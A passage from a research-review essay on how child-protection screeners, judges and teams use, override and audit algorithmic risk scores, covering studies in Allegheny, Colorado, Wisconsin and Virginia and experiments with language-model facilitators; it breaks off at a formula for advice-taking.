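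A judge who departs from an algorithm's recommendation is not always making a mistake, because the judge may be pursuing a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where the state introduced risk scores partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Judges changed their sentences in response, but the study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their departures from the recommendations were systematic. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marriage and employment were associated with greater leniency, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Someone could defend a lighter sentence for a young defendant even if it led to some more reoffending, but no similar argument justifies the racial pattern.

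Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too much on scores. In an earlier version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. That should reassure people who fear that judges will defer to the scores automatically, but not those who expected the scores to improve sentencing.

Newer research tries to account for what else the decision-maker knew. *Triage Score* (2026) analyzes another randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, and compares judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone. It accounts for the affidavits in which police explain an arrest. Without them, a judge can look inconsistent for treating two cases differently when the recorded facts match but the affidavits describe very different conduct. Studies of child abuse hotlines have the same problem if they leave out what the caller said.

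### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Information that the model lacks helps only people who know which of it matters. Both the better and the worse bail judges saw facts that the algorithm did not use, but some of those facts led the worse judges to make mistakes.

People learn what matters through feedback, and most screeners get little. In laboratory studies, participants predicted reoffending fairly well when they learned immediately whether each prediction was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that accuracy was considerably lower in studies without that feedback. A screener who closes a report usually hears about the child again only if someone calls again or something terrible happens. The agency could send screeners the results of investigations and later reports, but it should include ordinary cases as well as disasters, because screeners who hear only about the tool's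 worst mistakes may stop using it.

Heavy workloads make it harder to use either kind of knowledge. Studies of automation in other fields suggest that time pressure and complex tasks make people more likely to accept a machine's recommendations. Having time to check the underlying records may have helped the Allegheny screeners correct for the fault. An agency that used a score to justify higher caseloads would give its staff less time for such checks.

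Concern about blame can affect whether staff follow an algorithm, even when its score gives them no new information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. This fits the idea that judges felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the recommendation if things went wrong.

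In child protection, fear of blame could give staff a reason to follow low scores as well as high ones. Staff should still be accountable for their decisions, because earlier studies of automation found that people who had to account for their performance showed less automation bias. An agency should therefore review whether a decision was reasonable given what the screener knew, and do so as often when the screener followed the score as when they overrode it.

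### Who may override, and who must approve it

The screener who heard the caller should be able to override the score, because that person is the most likely to have information the model lacks. If only a supervisor could override it, the screener would have to relay that information first, and some might be lost. An agency would struggle to identify its best overriders, like the few judges in the bail study, and reserve the power for them. Telling someone whose overrides are right 60 percent of the time from someone who is right half the time would take about 190 overrides with known outcomes for each person, and few screeners would make that many.

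Requiring approval for only one kind of override makes it harder than the other. Allegheny required approval to close flagged referrals, which protects children if screeners tend to close too many high-risk cases, but could also lead to needless visits. To learn whether the requirement helped, the county could have randomly applied it to only half of the referrals near the threshold, then compared what happened to the children in each group.

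Allegheny and some juvenile courts have also asked for written reasons. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the safeguards that researchers still need to evaluate. If only overrides require a written reason, staff have another incentive to follow the score. A better rule would require staff to write one line for every decision, stating the fact that mattered most. After a year, the agency could check which reasons had led to good overrides. It might find that staff were taking seriously a fact that gave them almost no information, as with the out-of-state address.

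### Auditing with later outcomes

An audit has to examine cases in which staff followed the score as well as those in which they overrode it:

| | Staff investigated | Staff closed the report |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Did the investigator find a child in danger? | Did the child later come to harm? |
| Low score | Did the investigator find a child in danger? | Did the child later come to harm? |

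Auditors can answer the questions about investigated families from agency files, though an investigator who knows the score may look harder for problems when it is high. For reports closed without an investigation, they need outside records, such as the hospital data in the Colorado trial. If staff override the algorithm to close a high-scoring report, the decision looks right if the child stays safe. If they override it to investigate a low-scoring family, the decision looks right if the visit uncovers danger. When the visit uncovers nothing, auditors should check whether staff had a good reason to investigate at the time.

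These comparisons still reflect both the quality of the decisions and differences between the families. Randomly withholding the score from some referrals, as in Dane County and Colorado, shows more clearly whether staff make better decisions with it. Auditors can then compare how many children in each group were harmed after staff closed the report.

Auditors should also look for patterns across cases. In Allegheny, staff screened in about 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were lowest. Individual screeners caught errors for months while the fault that caused them continued. Anyone monitoring how often staff screened in the lowest-scoring referrals could have noticed the repeated disagreement with the software and asked staff about it.

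### Auditing with planted errors

An agency can test whether staff notice errors by changing the score on an old referral in a known way. The test gives an answer the same day, while later outcomes take years to arrive and never reveal every missed child. The agency should run it in training sessions, because giving staff a false score on a current referral could lead to the harm the audit is meant to prevent. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that nobody could ethically have created the Allegheny fault as a field experiment.

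The test must also include correct scores, or staff could pass by overriding everything. In the example of 200 cases, Team A catches 70 percent of the wrong scores and overrides 12.5 percent of the correct ones, while Team B catches 20 percent and overrides 25 percent. Both teams make 48 overrides, so the total alone would not show this difference. Even 40 planted errors give only a rough estimate, since a team that catches 28 might have a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 84 percent.

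The planted errors should resemble the ways a tool can fail. Some could copy the Allegheny fault by blanking out part of a family's history, to test whether staff check the records. Others could pair a correctly calculated low score with a call describing a serious new injury. A screener might catch one kind of problem but often miss the other, so screeners might need different help. Staff may be more alert in a test than on a busy workday, so the results are probably closer to their best performance than their usual one.

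### Keeping the ability to disagree

Many of Allegheny's screeners had an advantage because they had learned the job before the tool arrived and were used to interpreting the raw records. Both papers on the fault raise the question of whether people trained only with the tool would do as well. The county has now used it for ten years, and child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so many current screeners may never have worked without a score.

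The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". When a machine takes over routine work, people lose the practice that maintains their skills, but they still have to step in when something goes wrong, which takes more skill. The child protection studies have not measured whether screeners have lost skills this way. The loss would be hard to notice, because screeners who can no longer read a file well may still agree with an accurate score most of the time.

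If staff recorded a decision both before and after seeing the score, they could practice using their own judgment on every case. Green considers this promising, although Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence on whether it improves how staff rely on the score as mixed. Recording two decisions takes extra time, and staff may put little thought into the first if they know the score is coming. An agency could discourage that by occasionally having them decide old cases without a score. If newer screeners did worse on those cases than their predecessors had at the same stage, the agency would know it was losing the people who could tell when the score was wrong.

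## What people with different experience and professions need

Deciding on a referral with the help of a risk score takes three kinds of expertise. The first is knowledge of the case, including what the caller said and what has changed in the home. The second is professional knowledge, such as what a toddler's bruise or a teenager's sudden rage may mean. The third is knowledge of the tool, including which facts the model uses, what it predicts and when it is likely to be wrong.

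Few people have long experience in the job, expertise in child welfare, and an understanding of how the model works. The screener who took the call knows the case best but may be new to the job. A therapist can interpret a child's behavior but has probably never learned how a regression model weighs an old jail record. A data analyst understands the weights but has never spoken to the family. Even people who have used a tool for years may not know how it works.

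### Senior and newer screeners in Allegheny County

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 76 call screeners in Allegheny County. The data covered 28,736 referrals on which staff had a choice, from December 2016 to the end of 2019. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the county introduced its tool and at least 300 afterward. Sixteen junior screeners started later and also handled at least 300 each. The other 49, whom the researchers classed as temporary staff, handled a quarter of the referrals.

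Senior and junior screeners saw similar scores, averaging about 13 out of 20, but senior screeners screened in more families at every score. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor:

| Rise in the chance of a screen-in | Senior screeners | Junior screeners |
|---|---|---|
| For each extra point of score | 0.8 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
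| From a score of 1 to a score of 20 | about 15 points | about 21 points |

These estimates imply that junior screeners were about 10 percentage points less likely than senior ones to screen in a family that scored 1, but only about 4 percentage points less likely at a score of 20. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely, perhaps because they had never done the job without it. Temporary staff followed it about as closely as senior screeners did, so lack of experience can't be the whole explanation.

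Nobody knows which group made better decisions, because the researchers had no good measure of which children later suffered harm. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, which could explain part of the gap.

The study is somewhat reassuring about people who have only ever worked with a score. When the county's software displayed scores that were too low, senior screeners screened in the affected referrals at a rate about 14 points higher than similar referrals with correct scores. The gap was about 15 points for junior screeners, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But the junior screeners worked alongside people who had learned the job without the tool, and they may have picked up habits that will be harder to learn once those colleagues leave.

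High turnover could also change how many families the county investigates. Senior screeners handled about 3,800 of these referrals a year and, at the average score of those referrals, were about 6 percentage points more likely than junior screeners to choose an investigation. If experience causes that gap, replacing all the senior screeners with junior ones would mean roughly 220 fewer investigations a year. Nobody would have decided on that change, which might be an improvement or a danger.

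### What Allegheny's screeners knew and what the county told them

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the same office. They watched staff take 32 calls and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions.

Staff tried to work out the reasons behind a family's record. Several earlier referrals can raise a score, but screeners asked whether these came from separated parents reporting each other during a custody dispute. In one case, staff overrode a high score because the tool had counted the risk from a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they screened in a low-scoring family because of what the caller said about a visiting relative. Since 2018 the tool has used the broad type of allegation, such as substance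 abuse by a caregiver, but not details like these.

This knowledge can also mislead, because a parent in a custody dispute may have a motive to lie and still be telling the truth. Kawakami and colleagues observed how staff reasoned but not whether they turned out to be right about the children.

Staff knew much less about the tool. The county gave them a three-hour training session before the launch, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, but few of the people Kawakami and colleagues met could remember learning which facts the model used. One screener asked the researchers how the tool worked. The county had published technical documents online but deliberately told its staff little, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who understood the model would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

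Staff therefore taught themselves how the tool worked by guessing a family's score before looking at it, and sometimes by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They learned correctly that earlier referrals and younger victims tended to raise the score. But they wrongly believed that adding more people always raised it, when having more children lowered it. A screener with that belief might dismiss a high score for a family with six children as inflated, even though the number of children had lowered it.

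Some of the tool's behavior baffled staff. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added new ones and watched it rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change in the information. Scores from about 10 to 14 were the hardest to use, and staff generally disregarded them.

#### Pressure from above and below

The county's analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the highest scores. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted following scores against their own judgment.

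People weren't always aware of this pressure in their own decisions. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then saw that screener switch from screening a family out to screening it in, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to trigger the default.

Staff who disagreed with a score could send written comments, but several said the replies only explained why the score was right, and some stopped commenting. The caseworkers who had to visit the families complained about investigations that seemed needless. Supervisors found it hard to explain decisions to investigate because the caseworkers couldn't see the scores. One supervisor screened out a family with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

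The study shows that staff may agree with a score because they are in a hurry or because someone is tracking their decisions. It covered 13 people from one office, so it can't show how often such pressure changed a decision.

### How a needs assessment came to set foster payments

The Allegheny designers had some reason to worry that staff would adjust what they entered. Staff at the Wisconsin agency Saxena and Guha studied did so routinely. Of the 80 meetings Saxena attended, 25 were planning meetings held within 45 days of a case arriving. The other 55 were later meetings about finding each child a permanent home, through return to the parents, guardianship or adoption.

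Staff there used the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment, which has 104 items covering eight areas of a child's life. Its designers meant it to help the people around a child share information and plan care. A caseworker fills it in from what the foster parents report, within 30 days of the child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months.

The state then reused the answers in an algorithm that recommends mental health services and sets both the level of foster care, from 1 to 5, and the payment to the foster parents. Higher needs lead to a higher level of care and a larger payment.

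This gave the people supplying the answers a stake in the result. Caseworkers told Saxena and Guha that the basic rate was too low and that good foster homes were scarce. If a family threatened to give up a child, a caseworker could raise the child's scores to increase the payment and keep the child from being moved again. Some foster parents also exaggerated children's problems for profit. One supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for the previous child and demanded the same for the next.

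The algorithm also cut foster parents' payments when a child's behavior improved. Parents who took a child to therapy and activities might therefore receive less money six months later. A supervisor said they could end up with half the rate of parents who made no effort.

Staff also adjusted scores to get children placed. For example, the algorithm might recommend a residential center for a child with severe needs when no center had an opening. Staff would then change the scores until the algorithm recommended a group home or foster home that had room, even if the people there were poorly equipped to look after the child.

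A program director denied that this was gaming the algorithm. The director saw CANS as in effect a policy, and staff had always interpreted policies to make them work for people. That fairly describes raising a payment to keep a child in a good home, but it is harder to defend a false record that makes a child with severe needs look suited to an ordinary foster home. Some children also went to therapy they didn't need because of the false scores, and the agency was left with unreliable data on children's needs.

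CANS shows a problem that can arise when people use the same set of answers to describe a child, find the child a placement and set a payment. Better training in scoring would not have solved it, since the agency had already trained and certified all its caseworkers.

### A second tool that predicts nothing

The agency built its own tool, 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients". It is based on trauma-informed care, in which staff ask what has happened to a child and how that may be affecting the child now. Staff score a case in seven areas, including the child's relationships, exposure to trauma and ability to cope with triggers, as well as the capacity of the caregivers.

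The tool shows how the scores change over the life of a case and links them to the team's notes. It makes no predictions. If a child's scores for coping with triggers start to fall, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do next.

Only one member of each team, a supervisor or a consultant on permanent placements, learns the detailed scoring rules. That person leads the meeting and scores the case while the others discuss the child. A supervisor told the researchers the meetings helped staff connect a child's past trauma with current problems. The meetings also gave new caseworkers regular access to experienced colleagues.

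The agency spent heavily to make this work, training staff in trauma, hiring experts, arranging specialist supervision and setting aside time for the meetings. Fifteen of the 20 people interviewed said they based their decisions on 7ei, and 16 said CANS had harmed social work practice.

Saxena and Guha conclude that 7ei led to better outcomes, but they relied on what staff said and did not measure how children fared. We also can't tell from the comparison why staff preferred 7ei, because it differs from CANS in several ways. It fits their training, comes with expert support and isn't used to set foster payments. If the state began using 7ei scores to set those payments, staff might start adjusting them, as they have with CANS scores.

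The tool also had no power over the courts. Even if parents completed every recommended program and made their home safe, the district attorney might still oppose the children's return because of an old conviction. Saxena and Guha warn that staff may abandon even a tool they like if it affects outcomes too rarely.

All of this comes from one agency in one state, and the 20 people interviewed included only two case managers and one clinical therapist. The study is strong evidence that reusing an assessment can corrupt it, because staff described how they did it and why. It can't show how common this is elsewhere.

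### Why transparency is not intelligibility

A tool is transparent if people can see how it works. It is intelligible to someone who can understand its output and use it for their task. CANS was fairly transparent, since caseworkers could see every item that went into it. Seeing the items helped them adjust the scores but not understand the children.

A boy's scores might worsen between January and July because he has begun to shout and break things. Anyone can look up which answers changed, but the clinical therapist told Saxena and Guha that the context mattered more, because children often behave worse when they start therapy and begin to face what happened to them. In that case, the worse scores could mean that treatment is working.

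Caseworkers instead wanted an account of the trauma beneath the behavior. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. Most caseworkers didn't know about the therapist's concern. A supervisor who heard about it from the researchers added that trauma may not show in behavior at all, so CANS might be measuring the wrong things.

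No explanation of the boy's score could satisfy both the therapist and the caseworkers, because the score did not use the information each wanted. The therapist needed the dates of treatment next to the changes in behavior, and the caseworkers needed the child's history.

Professions also differ in what they record. Saxena and Guha cite earlier research in which therapists using CANS identified mental health needs more often than caseworkers did. Therapists are trained to spot these needs, but they also earn money by treating them. Caseworkers who identify a need have to find a provider and book the appointments. A difference between two people's scores may therefore reflect their skills, their incentives or both.

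### Testing explanations with screeners

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. They drew on 55 earlier papers to list problems people have when using a model's predictions, with possible remedies. Explanations might help people who distrust a model or disagree with it. But when a model predicts something irrelevant to the decision, the only remedy listed is to retrain it to predict something else.

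The researchers watched the county's screening teams, then had three teams decide old referrals with a score. They built five displays and tested them with 12 people from outside the field and 13 child welfare experts. They concluded that the most useful display for this work lists how much each fact about a family raised or lowered its score.

In a regression, the usual way to calculate a fact's contribution is:

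contribution = b × (x − average x)

Here b is the weight on the fact, x is the family's value and "average x" is the value for a typical family. The contributions add up to the difference between this family's z, the weighted sum that determines its predicted risk, and that of a typical family. In a made-up example, a typical family has a z of −2.2, which is a 10 percent chance of removal. Another family's facts contribute:

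| Fact | Contribution to z |
|---|---|
| Six earlier referrals, compared with an average of two | +0.8 |
| An earlier court case | +0.5 |
| No child under three | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.0 |

This family's z is −1.2, which corresponds to a 23 percent chance of removal. If the screener knows that four of the six referrals were groundless complaints from a father seeking custody, setting those four aside removes the 0.8 they added to z and lowers the chance to about 12 percent. This figure is rough, because the developers fitted the weights to families that included other custody disputes. But the screener can see how much the complaints affected the estimate, whereas Allegheny's staff had to guess.

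Such a list also fits how screeners already work. Zytek and colleagues saw teams spend much of their time weighing signs of danger against signs of safety. Allegheny's screeners asked Kawakami and colleagues for similar help, including the top three facts behind a score, how much each relative contributed to it, and a way to remove a fact and see how the score changes.

The evidence for these lists is still limited. Zytek and colleagues left the lists' effect on decisions to later research, and they warn that explanations can create biases. One of the four researchers, Vaithianathan, had also helped bring the model to the county. A list of the facts a model used also leaves out any fact the model didn't have. Staff who study six contributions from old records may pay less attention to the injury the caller has just described.

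#### What language models add

A language model could write a different explanation for each reader from the same file, but a 2026 study of a Canadian agency's case notes by Moon and colleagues suggests that these explanations may be less reliable for longer cases. A model judged whether each of about 6,000 notes showed work toward the goals in a family's plan, and a researcher judged the same notes by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement), was 0.60 for cases that closed within 145 days but 0.40 for cases lasting about eight to 13 months.

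Some of the errors came from a small, older model that didn't recognize local hospital names or mental health terms. A current model would probably do better. But people at the agency could also disagree about what counted as relevant. One family's plan called for the caseworker to connect the parents with a mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. Managers might call that irrelevant to the goal, since mediation wasn't the caseworker's job, while frontline staff might see it as the way to keep the family's trust. A better model can't settle this disagreement, so an agency has to decide whose idea of relevance an explanation should follow.

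### Designing for a mixed team

These studies suggest giving each person an explanation that answers the question their job raises:

| Person | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Call screener | Does what I heard change what this score means? | The main facts behind the score, whom they concern, and what the model leaves out |
| Supervisor | Why does the screener disagree with the score? | The same list next to the screener's reason |
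| Investigator | Why am I visiting this family? | The allegation and the team's reason for screening it in |
| Case manager | What may lie behind this child's behavior? | The child's history and known triggers |
| Therapist | Why has the behavior changed? | A timeline of behavior, treatment and moves between homes |
| Data analyst | Is the tool failing for some families? | Error rates by group and over time |

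The investigator's row omits the score because the reason for the visit is more useful and less likely to bias what the investigator sees.

#### Training

Screeners need to know which facts the model uses, whether each important one raises or lowers the score, and what the model leaves out, but not how to fit a regression. An agency could turn the Allegheny guessing game into training by having staff predict the scores of old referrals, then showing them how much each fact contributed. Someone who believed that more children meant a higher score would learn within an hour that they were wrong.

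Keeping a model's workings secret does little to stop staff from gaming it. Most of the Allegheny model's facts come from records that screeners can't change, and staff learned to experiment with the rest anyway. An agency can do more by removing the motive. For example, if a separate review sets foster payments, a caseworker can describe a child honestly without costing the foster parents money. The agency can also spot-check the few facts that staff enter themselves.

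Training in the profession matters as much. Senior and junior screeners could decide the same past referrals separately and then compare their reasons. This would pass on what senior staff know before they leave. It would also expose habits worth dropping, since the Allegheny data don't show that the senior screeners were right.

#### Staffing

The 7ei meetings suggest that not everyone has to be an expert in the tool, as long as someone in the room is. Assigning people at random doesn't ensure that. Suppose a county draws teams of five at random from 170 workers, roughly as the Colorado trial county does, and gives 34 of those workers extra training in the tool. About a third of its meetings would include none of the 34. The county would have to train almost half of its workers to bring that below one meeting in 20. It could instead put one trained person on each day's schedule.

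When a team relies on one expert in the tool, the other members may defer to that person about the family as well. The expert should explain what the score can and can't reflect, while the person who knows the case describes the family. An agency also needs several such experts, or a single resignation could leave its teams guessing about the tool again.

#### Available services

Saxena and Guha argue that designers should consider an agency's resources, since staff can't follow a recommendation to use a bed the agency doesn't have. But a tool that recommends only what is available would hide the shortage. It would be better to record what each child needs separately from what the child receives. Staff could then place a child in the best home available without changing the assessment, and the agency could count how many children were waiting for a better one.

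The same applies to tools that find more people to help. Another algorithm at the Wisconsin agency refers children who may be at risk of sex trafficking to a specialist team. According to Saxena and Guha, the team received a flood of referrals but no extra staff, so the children who most needed its expertise got too little attention. Before introducing a tool like this, an agency should compare the number of cases the tool is likely to refer each week with the number the specialists can see.

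## How teams discuss a score

A five-person screening team can combine knowledge of the case, professional training and an understanding of the tool, when no single member has all three. But the team can fail to use all of this if a member with relevant knowledge stays quiet or the team settles on an answer too early.

### What a group adds and what it can lose

Groups can correct individual mistakes. If five people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a referral correctly, and they decide independently, a majority vote will be right about 68 percent of the time. If four of them copy whoever speaks first, the group will be right only 60 percent of the time. People are more likely to copy a first speaker who is their supervisor, and Colorado's screening teams include at least one supervisor. Reading out a score before anyone has spoken can have a similar effect, because people who all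 lean toward the same number are no longer judging independently.

Groups can also pool what their members know, but they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member receives different facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment using such a task, describes how groups bring up shared facts more often than facts only one member holds, and how people mostly offer facts that support the option they already prefer.

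Probability explains part of the first habit. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. If all five know a fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If only one person knows it, the chance is 30 percent.

In the Colorado trial county, a team member typically looks up one source of records while a colleague types the main points into a shared document, so everyone can see what was found. But anything a caseworker remembers from another case gets into the document only if they mention it.

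### Teams that opened the score last

Transcripts of 41 Douglas County meetings show what teams do with a score after they have formed a view. The meetings covered 207 referrals, and teams spent about 12 minutes on each. The county randomly chose which teams could see scores, and those teams opened the score only after their first discussion.

When the score matched the team's view, staff said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score.

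Middling scores frustrated staff. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so it opened the score for help and found an 8. "It's like, eh?" said one member. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a third thought scores in the middle were useless.

When a score contradicted the team, staff looked for a fault in the score and seldom reopened their own decision. They gave three kinds of reason:

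- The score relied too much on the past. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns.
- The score gave too much weight to one fact. Staff put one high score down to a parent's drinking, although the report said the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- The score missed the context. In four cases, staff defended closing a report by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or a referral to a substance abuse counselor.

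Only two decisions changed. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. The score was 16. A caseworker then brought up the child's lacerations again. A colleague said they could be scratches, but the caseworker replied that the report had not ruled out abuse, and the team reversed its decision.

The other report alleged sexual abuse. The team had screened it out because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable", and wanted somebody to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation. In both cases, seeing the score led staff to reconsider a concern that was already in the report.

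#### What the regression adds

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores were associated with more investigations. Their logistic regression found no significant link (coefficient −0.02 per point of score, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They took this to confirm that scores led staff to reconsider only in isolated instances.

The transcripts are better evidence for that conclusion than the regression is. The regression's estimate is so imprecise that the odds of an investigation could have fallen by about 85 percent or tripled between a score of 1 and a score of 20. Even a clear link would not have proved that the score influenced anyone, because a troubling history can both worry staff and raise the score. The score could also have had an influence despite the missing link. In the Colorado trial, the score and the decision to investigate were barely related too, yet teams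 that could see scores chose better.

The randomized trial in Douglas County did find a small effect. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the tool hardly changed their decisions on low-risk referrals but were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk ones. Both reversals in the transcripts went in that direction.

### Sound judgment or self-confirmation?

A team may be right to explain away a score. The Douglas score did not use the new report, so staff who said it did not reflect a recent divorce or a fresh injury were describing a real limitation. They had also already read most of the history behind the score, and counting that history again would have been a mistake.

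How much a score should change a team's estimate depends on how well the team has already weighed the history behind the score. Suppose a team puts the chance that a child is in danger at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a score that is three times as common among children in danger as among other children. If the score were entirely new information, the odds would rise to 3 to 4, a chance of 43 percent. If the team had already weighed the same history properly, the chance should stay close to 20 percent. Ignoring the score is reasonable only to the extent that the team did weigh the history, and teams spent about three minutes on average doing so.

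Other details in the transcripts look more like self-confirmation. The score had the same limitations when it matched the team's judgment, but nobody mentioned them then. Some of the explanations were also based on mistakes about the tool. Staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. They guessed that sexual abuse allegations or drinking had an especially large effect on the score, without knowing which facts affected it most.

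Some explanations are hard to classify. One team closed a report of physical and supervisory neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school. This may be a fair judgment that the allegation fell below the legal threshold, or it may be a list of reassuring facts from someone who had already decided. The study did not track the children's outcomes, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

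Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Test | Sound judgment | Self-confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stated reason with how the model works | The reason is true | The reason is often false |
| Ask for the score's likely weaknesses before the team sees it | The team names the same weakness before and after | The weakness appears only after a disagreement |
| Give matched teams the same old referral with a high or a low score | Teams identify the score that doesn't fit the facts | Teams find fault with whichever score contradicts them |
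| Follow the children whose high scores staff dismissed | They come to little more harm than other children | They come to much more harm |

The Colorado trial offers some evidence of the last kind. Among children who scored 20 but whose reports staff closed, those whose teams had seen the score came to less harm afterwards, although the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. So teams there seem to have had good reasons for setting aside many of the highest scores. The same may not be true in Douglas County, where staff were new to their tool and saw the score at a different point.

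Douglas staff sometimes guessed the score before opening it, which comes close to the second test. If a caseworker says in advance that a family with 29 earlier referrals will score high, and that those referrals aren't relevant to the new report, the caseworker isn't inventing an excuse after seeing the score. The county could have had teams write these guesses down.

### Teams that heard the score before discussing

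In the Colorado trial, a team member read the caller's full allegation aloud. Then someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score for each child and read it to the group. The team discussed the referral with the score in mind until everyone agreed on a response.

Grimon and Mills used the teams' notes to test whether the score changed these discussions. They trained a program on the notes from about 11,000 referrals to sort the text into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics alone whether a team had seen a score. Their predictions had an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, so the discussions changed only a little.

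The researchers also counted words that might show how discussions changed when a score was available. With a score, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). The increase in words about time came mainly from families with middling or high scores, who had more history to compare with the present.

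The researchers suggest that the score prompted staff to ask what had changed in the family. That would explain how teams made better choices without following the score, but the word counts only weakly support it. The researchers chose the word groups with the tool's design in mind. The screen listed a score for each child, so it could have prompted staff to write "sibling" without thinking more about siblings. Notes also vary in detail and leave out much of what people say. Recordings like those from Douglas County, made with and without scores, would be a better test.

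#### Does a bigger team help?

Most teams in the trial had four to six members. The tool may have reduced harm more in larger teams, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell. On some measures, disparities between groups of children narrowed more in larger teams. The county did not assign team sizes at random, so harder cases or more experienced staff could explain these patterns.

Larger teams take more staff time. Five people discussing a referral for 12 minutes use an hour of it, and each extra person adds 12 minutes. In the earlier voting example, going from five independent members to seven would raise the accuracy of a majority vote only from 68 to 71 percent. An extra person helps more if they bring a kind of knowledge the team lacks.

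### What controlled experiments found

The two Colorado counties differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what effect the order of events had. Experiments can isolate the effect of one feature of a discussion, but most use participants who have no training in making the kind of decision being studied.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They saw the COMPAS tool's prediction from the start, and groups had to reach a consensus in an online chat.

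| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. COMPAS was right in only about 57 percent of these cases, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out, and the difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. The gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was much smaller for groups (1.8 percentage points) than for individuals (14 points), but other measures of fairness showed no clear difference.

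In the chat logs, many groups opened with the tool's prediction and some used it to end an argument, which may explain why they relied on it. One participant wrote, "I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Colorado's teams also had to agree, so a score could become a tiebreaker there too. But the experiment's participants were not professionals, and they all read the same short profile, so nobody had a private fact to contribute.

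#### Software that argues back

The same team then tested a remedy in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 350 people in 120 groups made similar predictions, but each person decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. In some groups, the language model GPT-3.5 then acted as a devil's advocate. It challenged either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view, either by asking a few questions at the start or by replying throughout the discussion.

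Only the version of the devil's advocate that kept challenging the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one (p = 0.047). The researchers tested four versions on several outcomes, so a result this close to the usual 0.05 cutoff could be due to chance. The improvement also came mainly on cases like those in the AI's training data, not on the group of defendants left out of that data, for whom the AI was least reliable.

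People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and thought less of the information their teammates provided. An agency that chose a meeting format based on staff preference might therefore reject the one that worked best.

#### Software that runs the discussion

A language model can also help without taking a side. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose whom to hire, with the relevant facts divided among them. A language model acting as facilitator raised the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate from 32.6 to 56.5 percent. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer. The researchers had designed it to counter information overload, unequal participation and early agreement.

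Earlier facilitators of this kind got groups to share more facts but did not reliably improve their decisions, so the design seems to matter. The task also had a known right answer that groups could reach by sharing facts, and a hotline report may not have one. Still, a Colorado team already has a human facilitator, who could draw out quiet members in the same way.

#### How far people move after deciding

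Experiments on individuals help with the question of order. Researchers often measure the influence of advice like this:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

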